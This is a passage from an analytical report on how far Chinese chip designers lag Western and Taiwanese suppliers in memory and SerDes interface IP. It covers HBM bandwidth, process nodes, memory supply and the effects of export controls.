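The HBM3E chip would write 2.7 times as fast as the HBM2E one, even with identical processors. This comparison uses maximum memory speeds, and real products often run their memory more slowly. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* gives 3 TB/s for an Nvidia chip with six HBM3 stacks.

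Operators can make up for part of the bandwidth difference by serving many users at once. The chip can then produce a token for each user every time it reads the model's weights, so total output rises until the chip's arithmetic speed becomes the limit. But each user's answer appears no faster, and the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation. Operators can also split the model across more chips, as Huawei did with CloudMatrix 384. Three accelerators with HBM2E together have slightly more bandwidth than one with HBM3E.

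For a Chinese accelerator designer, getting newer memory matters more than getting the last few gigabits per second from the PHY. If the designer had six HBM3E stacks but a PHY that reached only 7.2 Gb/s, the stacks would carry 5.5 TB/s and the model would generate 79 tokens a second. That is about a quarter less than at full speed, but twice as fast as with HBM2E.

This also explains the appeal of stacking DRAM directly on the processor. *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (Read, 2026) reports the company's claim that its chip has more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's H200. If the claim is correct, a 14 nm chip without HBM has more memory bandwidth than any Ascend chip, because the H200's 4.8 TB/s is more than the Ascend 950DT's 4 TB/s.

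### Skill, process, memory and packaging

A less advanced process slows Chinese and American designs by roughly the same proportion. Niuxin's DDR5 block is 24% slower on the Chinese process than on the more advanced node. Synopsys' HBM3 PHY reaches 9.6 Gb/s on TSMC's latest 3 nm process, according to Design & Reuse's *HBM3 PHY on TSMC N3P*, and its *HBM3 PHY in TSMC (N5, N6, N7)* lists 7.2 Gb/s, or 25% less, on the 5 to 7 nm processes. Part of that difference may come from newer engineering in the 3 nm version. Cadence's PHY is a little faster at 7 nm, reaching 8.0 Gb/s according to Design & Reuse's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM3E) 3 PHY for TSMC N7*.

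A Chinese PHY that runs at 7.2 Gb/s on a 7 nm-class process would match the speed of Synopsys' block on TSMC's process of that class, so that speed isn't evidence of weak design. The process limits the speed for everyone, and Chinese designers are behind mainly because they can't move to a better process at home.

Porting a design to another manufacturing process takes time for every supplier. Bhatnagar (2026), in *Cadence Tapes Out 32GT/s UCIe IP Subsystem on Samsung 4nm Technology*, describes a Cadence design that built on blocks already proven at the same speed, yet Cadence still had to tape it out again for Samsung in 2026. This ordinary delay explains some of the lag on domestic processes. The rest comes from SMIC's closed documentation, scarce wafers and young libraries, and from suppliers' choice to serve TSMC and Samsung customers first.

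SerDes designs built on foreign processes are the clearest test of design skill, because they need neither HBM nor unusual packaging. Montage's lag of 3.3 years on PCIe 6.0 and Innosilicon's lag of four years or more on 224G are therefore the best estimates of the skill gap. Even these may overstate it, because Chinese customers had little use for 224G links while their accelerators ran at 112 Gb/s or less, so suppliers had less reason to hurry.

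Innosilicon had HBM3 silicon within about 18 months of GUC, but the first Huawei chip in that class shipped four years after Nvidia's. Circuit design can't account for most of that delay. The manufacturing process, memory supply and packaging all contributed, and their delays can't simply be added up because companies work on them at the same time.

Memory supply is probably the largest of the three. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. CXMT has sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned to offer HBM3E by 2027, according to *China's CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei* (Zuhair). Chinese companies had relied for years on HBM stockpiled before the export controls.

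According to TrendForce (2025), CXMT began mass production of LPDDR5X, a type of low-power DRAM, in May 2025. By that November, Huawei was selling phones with a Chinese-made LPDDR5X interface. In contrast, there is no confirmed HBM3 PHY on SMIC's processes. Testing one requires an interposer and scarce memory stacks. The interposer looks like the smaller obstacle, because Moore Threads reports volume production with a Chinese one.

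### What others estimate

Published estimates of China's lag in interface IP, in years, are hard to find. Analysts usually measure the gap in manufacturing or memory instead. Notebookcheck's *China's CXMT makes important brakthrough to produce HBM3E memory chips*, which draws on reporting by The Information, puts Chinese memory about two generations behind South Korea even after CXMT began trial production of HBM3E. That estimate fits the product table, where Huawei's newest chip is in the HBM3 class and Nvidia moved on to HBM3E in 2024. But it applies to DRAM factories, and a PHY designer can be much closer to the leaders than the memory makers are.

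Chinese suppliers themselves describe the gap by market segment. An article on the Chinese site Laoyaoba, which otherwise promotes Niuxin's products, says that domestic interface IP has broken into the low and middle of the market but that high-end blocks still suffer from outdated processes and insufficient performance. VeriSilicon rates its own interface project as only "domestically advanced", which also suggests a gap.

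*China's AI chips hit three walls* (Li, 2026), a trade press article, describes a contest that now involves memory, packaging, links between chips and system design as well as the manufacturing process. On that view, no single number of years can describe the gap. The differences between rows in the lag table support this conclusion.

### Narrowing or widening

The newest standards offer some evidence that the gap will close. The standard lag was up to 7.2 years for DDR5, whose first silicon dates from 2018, and up to 1.5 years for HBM3, which dates from 2022. For LPDDR6, Innosilicon announced its block eleven weeks after Cadence announced the tape-out of one with the same top speed.

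Much of this trend could simply reflect how little time has passed since the newer interfaces appeared. An interface that first worked in March 2025 cannot yet show a lag of more than 1.7 years, however far behind China is, so long lags appear only in old standards. The 224G SerDes and HBM3 both date from 2022, and the SerDes lag has already passed four years. The LPDDR6 dates also compare an announcement with a tape-out. The safest conclusion is that China has caught up considerably in memory PHYs on foreign processes, but there is no comparable evidence for SerDes.

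Growing demand is one reason to think Chinese suppliers could catch up. Export controls have sent them customers who would once have chosen Synopsys, and China's whole chip design industry is approaching 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) in size ahead of schedule, according to Li (2026), in *China's IC design boom nears CNY1 trillion*. But the same article reports deeper gaps in computing architecture and highly skilled staff. Suppliers with more money can quickly make more test chips, but their engineers may need to work on several generations of SerDes to become good at designing them.

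Chinese memory research is improving too. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) reports that Huawei and CXMT will present work at the ISSCC circuits conference in February 2027, alongside Samsung and SK Hynix. A conference paper can precede volume production by years, and an HBM factory also needs good yields on stacked dies. Still, more domestic HBM would help PHY designers, who need samples to test with.

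The main reason to expect a wider gap is that the newest Western and Taiwanese blocks depend on 3 nm and 2 nm transistors. In September 2026 GUC announced a 2 nm PHY for HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, at 16 Gb/s per pin. With 2,048 data wires, one stack would carry 2,048 × 16 ÷ 8 = 4,096 GB/s, slightly more than the total memory bandwidth of an Ascend 950DT. SMIC's customers still use 7 nm-class processes and their close successors, and each new standard is harder to meet with those transistors than the last.

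A designer without the fastest links can use more wires at a lower speed. Two UCIe links at 32 Gb/s carry as much as one at 64 Gb/s, and a chip with a less powerful processor needs less bandwidth. The length of the die's edge limits how many links fit. GUC's 32 Gb/s design carries 10 Tb/s per millimetre of edge and its 64 Gb/s design carries 21, so the slower design needs about twice the length for the same bandwidth, and the HBM interfaces need space on the same edge. This workaround will probably serve for a generation or two and then take up too much of the edge, unless designers move to stacked memory or optical links.

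Chinese suppliers' dependence on foreign foundries is a more immediate risk. Nearly all the short lags in the table come from companies that could test their designs at TSMC or Samsung. If the US put Innosilicon or Zhongyin on the Entity List, the listed company would have to start its next blocks on a Chinese process, and its standard lag would quickly grow toward the domestic-process lag. It would also move its best engineers onto SMIC ports full-time, which could shorten the domestic-process lag after a few years. Zhongyin has already begun that move voluntarily, and its LPDDR5X test chip should soon give an early sign of how well it can work.
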